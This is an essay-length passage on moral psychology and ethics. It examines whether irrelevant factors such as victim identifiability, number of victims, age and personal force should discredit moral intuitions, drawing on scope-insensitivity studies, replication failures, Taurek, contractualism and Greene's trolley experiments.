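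In every argument of this sort, a general judgment that some factor doesn't matter conflicts with a verdict on a particular case. Königs (2020), in *Experimental ethics, intuitions, and morally irrelevant factors*, observes that the argument can work only if the general judgment can override the verdict, and asks why it should.

One answer, which Königs considers the most natural, is to trust the stronger intuition, however general or specific it is. But then a strong intuition about a particular case can overturn a general judgment about which factors matter. Suppose the panel member believes that a patient's age should never count in itself. She then considers a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old who would each gain five years from the kidney, and feels certain that the younger one should have it. She might reasonably conclude that age matters after all. An experiment that revealed the influence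 of age on her votes would have helped to show her that her general judgment was wrong.

The alternative is to say that general judgments always outrank verdicts on cases. Some philosophers, including Howard Nye, accept this. Nye holds that case verdicts only illustrate principles and don't support them. On that view, a case verdict can't overturn the general judgment, but there is little point in attacking the verdict, because a moral theorist who never relied on case verdicts loses nothing when psychologists discover what causes them. Königs is criticizing Greene's attempt to undermine a whole family of moral theories, which he thinks works only if case verdicts are important evidence for those theories and yet easy to overrule.

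*Intuitions, Experiments, and Armchairs* (2014) disputes the view that case verdicts deserve no weight at all, and rejects three arguments for it, from disagreement, framing effects and debunking explanations. If that is right, it makes more sense to compare the strength of the case verdict with the strength of the judgment that the factor is irrelevant each time, as Königs prefers. He accepts that particular arguments from irrelevance can succeed this way, and doubts only that the method could discredit most of the verdicts that Greene opposes. Finding local errors doesn't require that. Most people are far more confident that race is irrelevant than they are about whether to throw Chip Ellsworth off a lifeboat, but for distance or age the comparison could easily go either way.

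Experiments may also matter to people who trust only principles. Three of the five questions in the trolley experiment by Uhlmann and colleagues were about general principles, so the victim's name may have affected those answers too, though the combined score doesn't show by how much. The order of cases may have had a similar effect on the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied. If the name did affect answers about principles, a person can't protect her principles from irrelevant influences just by refusing to rely on cases. Her judgments about what is irrelevant might then need checking too.

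### Suspect choices in economics

Economists have a related problem. They usually treat people's choices as the best guide to what is good for them, but a worker may choose pension A when it is the default on the form and pension B when that is the default. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to evaluate such choices without a theory of what is truly good for people. They describe a choice situation as a pair $(X, d)$, where $X$ is the set of options and $d$ is an ancillary condition, a feature such as the default that can affect the choice but that the economist does not count in evaluating the options. If $C(X,d)$ is the set of options the person would be willing to choose, then $x$ ranks above $y$ when

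$$y \notin C(X,d) \quad \text{for every situation } (X,d) \text{ in which both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are available.}$$

The worker would choose A in one situation and B in another, so neither pension ranks above the other. This is much like withholding judgment about two conflicting verdicts. Bernheim and Rangel then allow economists to set aside a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options or their consequences. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. This behaviour isn't evidence that they want to be run over. If it turned out that the worker had misread the form on which B was the default, the economist could set that choice aside and rank A above B.

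Bernheim and Rangel's test for a suspect choice depends on evidence about attention, memory and understanding, so an economist can apply it without first deciding which pension is better. A moral learner could use the same test on a judge who was too tired to follow the evidence. Deciding what counts as an ancillary condition is harder, and Bernheim and Rangel admit that it is not always clear whether something is a feature of the options or of the situation. Their test also wouldn't flag the liberals who treated Chip and Tyrone differently. They may have understood both cases, so a learner who wants to discount their verdicts still needs the premise that race should not count.

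## Insensitivity to the number of victims

A judgment can also go wrong by failing to respond to something that matters, and the usual example is the number of victims. Scope insensitivity is the tendency for people's concern, or the amount they are willing to pay, to barely increase with the number of people they could help. Whether this is a mistake depends partly on what people are doing when they name a sum of money, though many writers treat it as an obvious error.

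### Birds, refugees and children

In May and June 1991, researchers asked shoppers in two malls in the Atlanta area about waterfowl that die in open ponds of waste oil. A proposed regulation would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass the cost on to consumers. The researchers randomly assigned each shopper to read that the ponds killed about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The shoppers wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to prevent those deaths. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports average answers of 80, 78 and 88 dollars, respectively. The median was 25 dollars in every group.

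Individual answers varied so widely that the survey could have missed a modest rise. Based on the published standard deviations, the 95 percent interval for the change from the 2,000-bird group to the 200,000-bird group runs from a fall of 21 dollars to a rise of 37. This is consistent with payments growing by almost half, but not with anything like a hundredfold increase. Exxon funded the work after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, when it expected to face damage claims based on surveys of this kind. Answers that didn't depend on the number of birds would have helped its case, but one of the researchers later wrote that the company had no influence on the choice of topics or the conduct of the studies.

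In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues kept the number of lives saved constant and varied the number of people in danger. In one experiment, 162 students considered sending a water-purifying plane to camps of Rwandan refugees. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated its benefit at 6.46 in a camp of 11,000 people and 4.54 in a camp of 250,000. They would have sent it in 93 percent of the small-camp cases but only 59 percent of the large-camp cases. These figures exclude the 17 percent of students who thought the plane would save substantially more lives in a small camp.

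The plane experiment has replicated more reliably than an earlier one, in which students compared each camp with a road or jobs programme. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both experiments, with 4,799 participants across both. They reproduced the plane result twice. In three attempts at the earlier experiment, they found the opposite of the original result: people preferred to save lives in the larger camp. The preference for saving a larger share of those in danger therefore seems to depend a good deal on how researchers set up the comparison.

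Some researchers think that concern can fall as the number of victims grows. Slovic (2006), in *Psychic Numbing and Genocide*, describes people who would go to great lengths to rescue one person but become indifferent when that person is one of many. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) tested for such a decline in *Compassion Fade* by asking Swedish students to donate to poor children, each shown with a name and photograph. Students said they would give an average of 37.7 kronor to one child and 26.3 to two. With real money the averages were 24.5 and 21.5, a difference that is statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a fall and ignores a possible rise. When 107 students each made real decisions about one, two and eight children, they gave an average of 24.9, 23.4 and 21.3 kronor, so the total fell slightly and the amount per child fell by almost nine tenths.

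*Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of this research by Butts, Lunt and colleagues (2019), calls such demonstrations common but says that explanations for them differ. Evidence from outside the laboratory gives the effect less support. According to *Compassion for all*, a working paper on crowdfunding, projects that seemed to help more people raised more money. This doesn't refute the experiments, since larger projects may differ in other ways that attract donors, but it is a reason not to assume that real donors give less when more people need help.

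### Why the number has so little effect

One explanation is that people judge by a single mental image. A shopper who reads about 2,000 dying birds probably pictures one bird covered in oil, and would picture much the same bird for 200,000. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* compares feelings to an on/off switch that responds to images and stories but not much to numbers. This would explain why Västfjäll and colleagues raised donations by presenting children as a family. Students offered 20.0 kronor to eight unrelated children but 32.1 to eight in one family photograph, about the same as to a single child. The experiment had only 131 participants across five groups, so the exact figures are uncertain.

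A second explanation compares numbers of deaths with brightness or loudness. A lamp makes an obvious difference in a dark room and hardly any in sunlight. Psychologists often describe this with a power function,

$$\psi = k\,n^{\beta}, \qquad \beta < 1,$$

where $n$ is the size of the stimulus, $\psi$ is how large it seems, and $k$ is a constant. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite a study by Summers and others in which judgments of deaths in war fitted an exponent $\beta$ of 0.32. When the researchers gave the same losses as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, which is almost proportional. An article from the British Academy traces diminishing sensitivity to the death tolls people usually hear about. Most fatal events kill few people, so differences between small tolls stand out more than differences between large ones.

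Diminishing sensitivity on this scale can't explain the bird survey by itself. With an exponent of 0.32, a hundredfold increase in deaths should multiply the response by about 4.4, from 80 dollars to roughly 350. A response of 88 dollars would require an exponent of about 0.02.

The third explanation is that a number is hard to evaluate on its own. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) illustrates this with an experiment on two dictionaries, one with 5,000 entries and a perfect cover, the other with 10,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the smaller one, because anyone can see that a cover is torn but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. The result was similar for saving polar bears. People who saw only one number offered no more to save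 200 bears than others offered to save 100, but people who saw both offered almost twice as much for the 200.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues saw a similar change when they asked 165 students to act as the head of a medical charity. The students first said how many lives a treatment would have to save to justify $10 million in funding, for each of three diseases presented on separate pages. About two thirds required more lives saved when the disease killed more people. Their median requirement was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The students then saw three treatments side by side, which would save 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 lives. The researchers report that a majority now ranked the treatments by lives saved, and about 16 percent by the proportion of victims saved.

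This suggests that most people think the number should count, even if it has little effect on them when they see it alone. A critic can then use a normative premise that the people she is criticising already accept. But showing options side by side also draws attention to whatever differs between them, and some people still prefer to save the higher proportion. In the earlier refugee experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked students whether it was better to save 4,500 people in the smaller camp or 4,500 in the larger one. About 44 percent chose the smaller camp, though nearly all of the students knew that the numbers saved were equal.

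### Whether the donor has made a mistake

Imagine a donor who would give 80 dollars to save 2,000 animals and 88 to save 200,000. She is invented, since each Atlanta shopper saw only one number. Her first 2,000 animals cost her 4 cents each, while the other 198,000 add only 8 dollars, or about 0.004 cents each. Someone who calls this a mistake might be relying on any of three premises:

1. Saving more lives is better than saving fewer.
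2. The value of saving lives rises in proportion to their number.
3. The amount a person gives must rise in proportion to the number of lives.

Her answers contradict only the third premise, which would require her to give 8,000 dollars for the larger group. The first two premises are about how good the outcomes are, so her answers could conflict with them only if the sums she names measure how good the outcomes are. Even then, her answers would fit the first premise, because 88 dollars is more than 80.

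The third premise is the hardest to defend. *Contingent Valuation* defines willingness to pay as the most a person would give up for an improvement. That amount depends on what else she could do with the money as well as on how good the improvement is. As a reader commented on LessWrong's *scope insensitivity* page, someone who would spend 100 dollars to save 10 swans can't spend a million to save 100,000 if she doesn't have that much.

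How much a limited budget explains depends on what the budget is. In one version of the model that Desvousges and colleagues use, a household with income $y$ is willing to pay

$$W = y\,(1 - e^{-m}),$$

where $m$ represents the strength of its preference for the improvement. Suppose $m$ rises in exact proportion to the number of animals. A household with an income of 35,000 dollars that would pay 80 for 2,000 animals would then pay about 7,200 for 200,000, so a limited income hardly excuses the donor. But if she sets aside only 88 dollars a year for such causes, and we use that as $y$, the formula gives 80 dollars for the smaller group and 88 for the larger. She could value the animals in exact proportion to their number and still give these answers. The awkward part is that she would spend ten elevenths of her yearly fund on 2,000 animals, which makes sense only if she expects few better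 uses for it.

A shopper who answers 80 dollars may be expressing an attitude rather than valuing the outcome. In 1999 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues argued that people often answer such questions this way, using a scale that happens to be in dollars. If 80 dollars means "I strongly object to birds dying in oil", a hundred times as many birds needn't make the objection a hundred times as strong. An economist who treated her answer as a price would then be the one making the mistake. Other people may be guessing at costs. In early discussion groups for the bird survey, many participants estimated what the programme would cost, when the researchers wanted to know what it was worth to them. The researchers reworded the question, but any shopper who still answered this way had little reason to respond to the number of birds, because covering a pond costs the same however many birds land on it.

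The second premise is more plausible, at least for people. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues defend it with the principle that "a life is a life", so the value of saving someone shouldn't depend on how many others are at risk or already safe. If each additional life adds the same value $c$, then saving $n$ lives is worth $cn$. With animals, a donor might care more about the survival of a population than about each individual. Shoppers were told that there were 8.5 million waterfowl on this migration route and that the ponds killed "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of them, depending on the version of the survey. Someone worried only about the population could reasonably treat all three versions as much the same.

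Some people also care about proportions when human lives are at stake. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* calls the preference for saving a higher proportion of victims non-normative, meaning it departs from a standard of good reasoning. That seems right if the only aim is to save lives and the plane saves equally many in either camp. But the 44 percent who preferred the smaller camp could see the numbers when they chose, so a critic has to argue for the standard, not just point out an oversight.

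### Taurek and the numbers

The philosopher John Taurek rejected the first premise in his 1977 article *Should the Numbers Count?*. He imagines six strangers who will die without a drug. One of them needs all of it, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people would give it to the five. Taurek would flip a coin, so that each of the six has an equal chance of living. He argues that each outcome is worse for those who die in it, and that nobody suffers five deaths. He also argues that the one could permissibly save himself if he owned the drug, and thinks this would be hard to explain if the death of the five were simply a worse outcome.

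Derek Parfit replied in 1978 that a person may be allowed to save himself even when it would be better if others lived. We give people some freedom to put their own lives first, but this doesn't make the outcomes equally good. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon later developed a different reply. If one stranger is on each side, a coin toss seems fair. If a second stranger joins one side and the rescuer still tosses the coin, the newcomer has made no difference to the decision, as though his life counted for nothing. A defender of Taurek can reply that the newcomer does count, since he gets the same chance as everyone else. Michael Otsuka objected that the newcomer tips the balance only together with the person beside him, so the argument weighs two people as a group against one, which Taurek had refused to do.

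Parfit's reply seems to answer the argument from ownership, but it doesn't prove that the deaths of different people add up. Still, most people believe it is better to save five people than one, and they are much surer of this than of Taurek's reasons for denying it. Taurek's argument also applies only where helping some people means failing to help others. If the 200,000 animals include the same 2,000, saving the larger group is better for 198,000 of them and worse for none, so Taurek can agree that it is the better outcome.

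The donor's case is different if each dollar directly saves animals. Suppose she gives 80 dollars to one rescue group, which saves 2,000 animals, and 88 dollars to another, which saves a different 200,000, and slightly more or less money would change these numbers in proportion. The first group saves 25 animals per dollar and the second about 2,270, so moving one dollar from the first to the second would save over 2,200 more animals for the same total donation. If she cares only about saving as many animals as possible, she has made a mistake, whatever her budget and whether or not value rises in proportion to the number saved. A follower of Taurek could still object, because 25 animals would no longer be rescued.

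If she decided to give proportionally, she would still have to choose which of the two sums to change. She could keep the 80 dollars for the smaller group and give 8,000 for the larger, or keep the 88 dollars for the larger group and give 88 cents for the smaller.

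## Favouring identified victims over statistical ones

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to do more for a particular person in need than for people who appear only as statistics. Yet naming one recipient and not the others does not change the choice a donor faces. The economist Thomas Schelling described the effect in 1968. He wrote that readers will send money if a newspaper reports that a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation, but few will do so on hearing that poorer hospitals will cause slightly more preventable deaths.

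The girl differs from the hospital patients in several ways. Readers know her name and perhaps her face, and she is one person rather than many. She will certainly die sooner without the operation, and the whole risk falls on her, while worse hospitals slightly raise the chance of dying for each of several million people. A death can also be certain when the risk is spread over many people, as when a factory leak is sure to kill one of 1,000 workers but nobody can tell which.

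Seeing a photograph of a victim has no obvious bearing on who should get help, but the size of the risk the victim faces might. So an experiment that changes both at once can't show whether donors are making a mistake.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, varied whether the victim had already been chosen and kept nearly everything else the same. Players who had kept their money in a game could give some of it to a player who had lost theirs, whom they knew only by a number. They gave more when the recipient had already been chosen than when the researchers were about to choose one. People also gave more to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses, when its letter said the family "has been selected" rather than "will be selected", though neither letter named a family.

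To separate the effect of identifying victims from the effect of their number, Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, described either one sick child or eight, with or without identifying details, mainly a photograph. Identifying the victims made people more willing to help mostly when there was only one child.

### Teaching donors about the effect

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (2006). They approached 121 people sitting alone in a university student centre in Pennsylvania and paid each five dollars to complete an unrelated survey. Each person also received a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Half the letters showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. The others gave figures on food shortages, such as the three million children affected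 in Malawi. People put whatever they chose to give in an envelope and sealed it.

Before reading the request, half of each group read a short lesson. It explained that people usually react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics, and mentioned the $700,000 that the public sent for "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen down a well in Texas. The average donations were:

| Request | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
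|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson more than halved gifts to Rokia but didn't reliably change gifts to the statistical victims. It had told people that they give "more" to identified victims, and some may have taken this to mean "too much". So the researchers gave another 99 people one of two versions of the lesson, one saying that people react more strongly to individuals and the other that they react less strongly to statistics. Average gifts ranged from $1.00 to $1.43, with no reliable differences. Because everyone in this experiment read a version of the lesson, the experiment can't show how much they would have given without one.

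In a third experiment, with 159 people, those who read Rokia's letter gave an average of $2.38, those who read the statistics gave $1.14, and those who read a letter combining the two gave only $1.43. In a fourth experiment, 165 people either did arithmetic problems or wrote down their feelings about words such as "baby" before they read the request. Those who had done arithmetic gave less to Rokia, but gifts to the statistical victims did not reliably differ between the two groups. Nobody did a neutral task, so the arithmetic could have lowered gifts to Rokia or writing about feelings could have raised them.

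The lesson shrank the gap between donations to the two requests from $1.66 to 10 cents, but this doesn't show that it corrected people's judgment. The gap would also have closed if people had given the statistical victims $2.83, as much as they gave Rokia. Small and colleagues accept this. They say there is no correct amount to give, so the bias lies only in caring inconsistently, not in giving Rokia too much or the others too little.

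They nevertheless call the lesson's effect harmful, because average donations across both requests fell from $2.00 to $1.31. That judgment also assumes that it would be better if these donors gave more. The assumption is plausible when the money feeds hungry children, but it doesn't follow from consistency. They also suggest that favouring children like Rokia may be a second-best arrangement, since the money could do more good elsewhere but many donors might give nothing without a particular child to help.

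The lower gifts are weak evidence of what donors think on reflection. People who settled on $1.36 after learning about the effect may have come to regard their earlier sympathy as excessive. But they had read only a paragraph about the effect, and thinking about millions of hungry people may have made a few dollars seem pointless. A learner that had only these donations as evidence would have no good reason to prefer $1.36 to $2.83 as the right gift to Rokia.

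Unlike the statistical request, Rokia's letter also said that the gift would change her life for the better. A donor who believed the letters therefore had a reason, apart from her name and photograph, to give more to Rokia.

### How well the effect has held up

In the group that read no lesson, the gap between Rokia and the statistics was nearly 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, pooled 41 studies and found an average correlation of only $r = 0.05$ between identifying a victim and helping, or about 0.1 standard deviations. They found the effect reliable mainly in studies with a single victim, or with features such as a photographed child, poverty that was not the victim's fault, and a request for money.

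Even that small average may be too high. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data with a method that allows for unpublished null results. Their estimate was $r = 0.002$, and the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. They then repeated the Rokia comparison and again found no effect ($\eta_p^2 = 0.000$, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.003). Even at the upper end of that interval, identifying the victim would account for only about 0.3 percent of the variation in donations. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication attempt and classes it as a failure. However, Maier and colleagues asked about hypothetical donations, while the original participants gave away real money.

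Kogut and Ritov's result has also been hard to reproduce. When other researchers repeated one of their experiments with 1,835 Americans, neither identification nor the number of children reliably changed how much people said they would give. These donations were hypothetical too, and were capped at five dollars. Many people chose the maximum, which may have hidden a small difference.

A more recent experiment with real donations gives the effect limited support. In *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026) analysed donations from 460 people who had watched one of three videos about drought in Somalia and could then give from a two-dollar bonus. Average donations were $1.02 after stories and photographs of individuals and families, $0.86 after charts, and $0.75 after a mixture. Only the difference between the stories and the mixture was statistically significant. That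 difference fits the earlier finding that adding statistics to Rokia's letter lowered donations. The difference between stories and charts, which is closer to the identifiable victim effect, could easily be due to chance.

A much larger dataset comes from an online game in which 257,000 people in 203 countries made over 2.7 million choices about whom to help. The effect of identifying a victim varied with the details of the choice, and such effects often reversed direction. Bekkers (2026), in *PREreview of Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions*, cautions that the players were volunteers who were probably interested in charity, and that only 18,820 of the choices had consequences for anyone. He also considers Lee and Feeley's analysis out of date.

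On this evidence, people have no strong general tendency to favour identified victims, though a photograph of one poor child may still raise more money than statistics in some settings. The evidence for the finding about teaching donors is even weaker. It comes mainly from one experiment with about thirty people in each group, and Maier and colleagues could not reproduce the gap that the lesson was supposed to remove.

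### Whether a name or photograph should count

People who do give more to an identified victim may or may not be making a mistake. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether language models can spot triggers of cognitive bias in news stories, treats the effect as a bias that gives the identified person too much weight. Its example is a story about a seven-year-old who loved football and drawing, with no figures on the disease that killed her. But a reader moved by this story might be giving her the weight that every such child deserves, and the others too little.

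The case against favouring a victim only because the donor can identify them is strong. Suppose two children are equally hungry, a donation would help them equally, and the donor has seen a photograph of only one. The donor knows more about that child, but the child does not need help any more than the other does. If the charity had photographed the other child instead, the donor would presumably have preferred that one, although neither child's situation would be any different. Children whom the donor knows only as statistics also have names and faces that other people know.

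*The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* describes research by Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky in which doctors were more likely to recommend extra low-cost tests and in-person visits when they considered an individual patient than when they set a policy for patients in general. But a policy applies to individual patients, so if an extra test is worthwhile for each of them, the policy should probably include it, unless giving it to everyone would use up resources that a single test would not.

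Some philosophers defend favouring identified victims on the grounds that these victims often face much larger risks than statistical ones. This argument does little to justify the choice Rokia's donors made, because many of the children in the statistics may have been just as close to starvation. It applies better to a choice between a patient who is about to die and a prevention programme that slightly lowers the risk for many people.

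### One certain death or a thousand small risks

Suppose Anna will certainly die unless a hospital gives her its whole supply of a drug. The same supply would remove a 1 in 500 risk of death from each of 1,000 other people. Everyone who survives will live another 40 years, and nobody can obtain more of the drug. Treating Anna saves one life, while protecting the others saves $1{,}000 \times 1/500 = 2$ lives on average, so someone who wants to minimise expected deaths would protect the others.

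Contractualists may disagree. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To decide what someone could reasonably reject, contractualists compare individual people's complaints, and they don't allow many small complaints to add up to a large one. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends measuring complaints ex ante, meaning before the outcome is known. A person's complaint then depends on how much they could lose, multiplied by the probability of losing it:

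$$\text{Anna: } 1 \times 40 = 40 \text{ years} \qquad \text{each of the others: } \frac{1}{500} \times 40 = 0.08 \text{ years}$$

Anna stands to lose 40 years, and each of the others the equivalent of about 29 days. On this view, her claim is much stronger than any of theirs, and this doesn't depend on her name or photograph.

Frick supports the ex ante view with examples about vaccination. In one, a million children will each lose the use of a leg to a virus unless they receive a vaccine that carries a one in a million risk of death. Every child's parents have good reason to want the vaccine. But contractualists who looked only at the final losses would compare a child who died from the vaccine with a child who lost the use of a leg, and might have to forbid vaccination.

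The ex ante view awkwardly implies that the hospital should treat Anna even if the drug could protect a million people instead of a thousand. Treating her would then lead to about 2,000 deaths on average, but each of the others would still have a complaint worth only 29 days. Frick avoids this result by holding that contractualism is only one part of morality and can be outweighed by concern for people's overall welfare. But then the strength of Anna's complaint doesn't settle whether the hospital should save her when it could instead save two lives on average.

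Michael Otsuka raises another objection in *Identified versus Statistical Lives*, a 2015 collection edited by I. Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal. He argues that when somebody is sure to die, that person's complaint should not count for less just because nobody knows who it will be. If exactly two of the thousand carry a fatal gene that no test can detect, each of them stands to lose as much as Anna, and the figure of 1 in 500 reflects only the doctors' ignorance. A defender of the ex ante view can answer that the hospital must justify its choice with the evidence it has, and on that evidence it is asking far more of Anna than of anyone else.

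Otsuka's objection has less force if it is uncertain whether anyone will die. The average number of deaths among the thousand is two in each of these versions, but the likely outcomes are very different:

| How the risks are related | Chance that nobody dies | Chance that two or more die |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two people carry the gene | 0% | 100% |
| Each person's risk is independent | 13.5% | 59.4% |
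| Either all 1,000 die or none do | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Someone who counts only expected deaths would protect the thousand in every version, while someone who relies only on ex ante complaints would always save Anna. A person who saves Anna only when the others will probably all survive isn't necessarily inconsistent, since she may care how likely anyone else is to die. No experiment on donations could show which of these people is mistaken.

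A further objection is that what the ex ante view recommends can change with time. Suppose 1,001 islanders know that one of them will be in Anna's position and the rest will each face the 1 in 500 risk, but not who that one will be. A rule of saving the person in Anna's position gives each islander a 2 in 1,001 chance of dying. A rule of protecting the others halves this to 1 in 1,001, so everyone has reason to choose it. But once Anna learns that she is the one, she has a much stronger complaint than anyone else, so the ex ante view supports saving her.

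Frick replies that people carrying out a policy must be able to justify each step to everyone at the time they take it. The islanders could not justify withholding the drug from Anna merely by saying that the rule had once been in her interest. But if they always give the drug to the person in Anna's position, they double everyone's original risk of dying. This is a good reason to hold Anna to a rule that she actually accepted in advance. The reason is much weaker if she has been ill since birth, because she never stood to benefit from the rule.

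## Greene's argument that personal force is irrelevant

Joshua Greene made the best-known attempt to discredit a moral judgment by tracing it to an irrelevant factor. He targeted the common judgment that it would be wrong to push one man to his death to save five others. Philosophers often cite this judgment against consequentialism, so discrediting it would weaken a common objection to the theory.

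### Switch and Footbridge

In the Switch version of the trolley problem, someone can hit a switch to divert the trolley from five workmen towards one. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of hitting the switch but not of pushing the stranger, though each act kills one person and saves five. Philosophers have long looked for a moral difference that would justify both verdicts. Berker (2009) writes in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that nearly every principle proposed seems to give the wrong answer in some other trolley case.

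Greene set out to explain the verdicts rather than justify them. In his dual-process theory, two kinds of mental process compete to determine a person's verdict. Automatic emotional responses drive deontological intuitions, which are immediate verdicts that fit constraints on how people may be treated. Slower, controlled reasoning drives consequentialist verdicts, which fit the aim of producing the best outcome. In both cases people can see that five deaths are worse than one, but the thought of pushing the stranger triggers an emotional response that usually overrides this reasoning.

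Greene and his colleagues published their first brain-imaging test of this idea in 2001. In the first experiment, nine people judged 53 short cases while lying in a scanner, and in the second, nine people judged 61. Some cases were "personal" dilemmas like Footbridge, some were "impersonal" ones like Switch, and others had no moral content, such as choosing a route for a turnip harvester. A dilemma counted as personal if the act would probably cause serious bodily harm to particular people and did not merely deflect an existing threat onto them. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that neuroscientists associate with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex. Impersonal ones produced more in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the parietal lobe, which neuroscientists associate with reasoning and working memory.

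The study also seemed to show that people took longer to approve of a personal harm (6.8 seconds on average) than to reject it (5.0 seconds), as if they first had to overcome an emotional reaction. But the personal dilemmas included some that almost everyone rejected at once, such as one in which an architect could push his hated boss off a building. When the researchers removed these dilemmas, no reliable difference remained.

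Greene accepts this and relies on later evidence. In a 2008 experiment, a distracting task slowed consequentialist answers but not deontological ones, though it did not make consequentialist answers less common. In 2005, Mendez and colleagues found that patients with a dementia that impairs emotion were three times as likely as other people to accept pushing the man. Studies of patients are better evidence than brain scans that emotion helps cause the verdict, because a scan shows only which brain activity accompanies it. Dale and Gawronski say in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that many cognitive scientists have rejected Greene's theory on empirical grounds, but his argument about force depends on only a small part of the theory.

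### The pole and the trapdoor

Pushing a man differs from hitting a switch in several ways. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) separated three of these differences by using four versions of Footbridge. In each, a bystander, Joe, can stop the trolley with the body of a workman wearing a heavy backpack. Joe uses personal force if his muscles generate the force that acts directly on the workman, whether he pushes with his hands or with a rigid object. Dropping the man through a trapdoor does not count, because gravity moves him.

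Each participant read one version and said whether the act was morally acceptable. The percentages come from Greene's (2010) *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a work in progress he circulated in reply to Berker.

| What Joe does | Touches the man | Stands near him | Uses personal force | Share who approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | 31% |
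| Pushes him with a pole | No | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | No | Yes | No | 59% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a distant switch | No | No | No | 63% |

Neither touch nor distance made a reliable difference, but force did. The paper reports 620 participants, but its listed groups add up to only 468. If the listed group sizes of 72 for the pole and 160 for the nearby switch are correct, the 26-point gap between these versions has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. If force is irrelevant, the calculation for the order of the files applies here too. At least 26 percent of people would change their answer between the two versions, so the error averaged over both is at least 13 percent.

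The researchers found a similar result in a story where someone has to lighten a speedboat to rescue five drowning swimmers and removes a passenger who can't swim. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 4 (permissible), 91 people gave average ratings of 2.28 for pushing him out by hand, 2.33 for pushing him with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that he fell off the back.

All these victims die as a means to the rescue. Greene and colleagues wrote another set of trolley cases to test whether force also matters when the death is a side effect. In two of them, a man on a narrow footbridge stands between Joe and the switch. In one, Joe knocks the man off as he runs for the switch. In the other, he deliberately pushes the man out of his way. Two further cases involve no personal force. Joe diverts the trolley onto a loop of track, where either a man's body or a heavy weight behind him will stop it.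 Among 366 participants, only the deliberate push drew reliably lower ratings than the rest, so force and intention made a reliable difference only when combined.

A reanalysis of 19 older dilemmas gave a slightly different picture. On the same scale as the speedboat ratings, the averages were:

| | Without personal force | With personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |
| Harm as a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |

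Force again lowered ratings only when the harm was a means. But even without force, participants rated harm as a means lower than harm as a side effect, which suggests that intention may matter by itself. Greene (2016) says force and intention have a powerful effect together, and calls this an approximate solution to the descriptive half of the trolley problem. It is still unclear what counts as personal force. The researchers, quoted in The Psychologist, ask whether throwing and pulling count as well as pushing.

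People might also have objected to pushing because they didn't believe the story. If they expected the trolley to roll over the workman and kill the other five anyway, they had good reason not to push him. The researchers excluded 31 people who said they couldn't suspend disbelief. The remaining participants judged the case and then estimated the chance that Joe's plan would turn out as described, worse, or better. Those who expected worse gave lower ratings, but the effect of force remained after the researchers adjusted for these estimates. Greene says that the same adjustment shrank the gap between Switch and Footbridge by only about 10 percent. Berker presents these doubts as a rival explanation that the researchers had found without noticing, but Greene is right to reply that they had measured the doubts on purpose and adjusted for them.

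### From the experiment to the verdict

The argument that Greene draws from these results has three steps:

1. People's verdicts on Footbridge respond to personal force. (empirical premise)
2. Personal force makes no difference to whether the act is acceptable. (normative premise)
3. So these verdicts are at least somewhat unreliable, and lose some of their authority as evidence of what is right.

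Greene compares this to research on juries in death-penalty cases. Studies suggest that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions, and race ought not to count, so some of the decisions are unfair. The studies don't establish that race ought not to count, but they support the argument by giving evidence that it does affect decisions.

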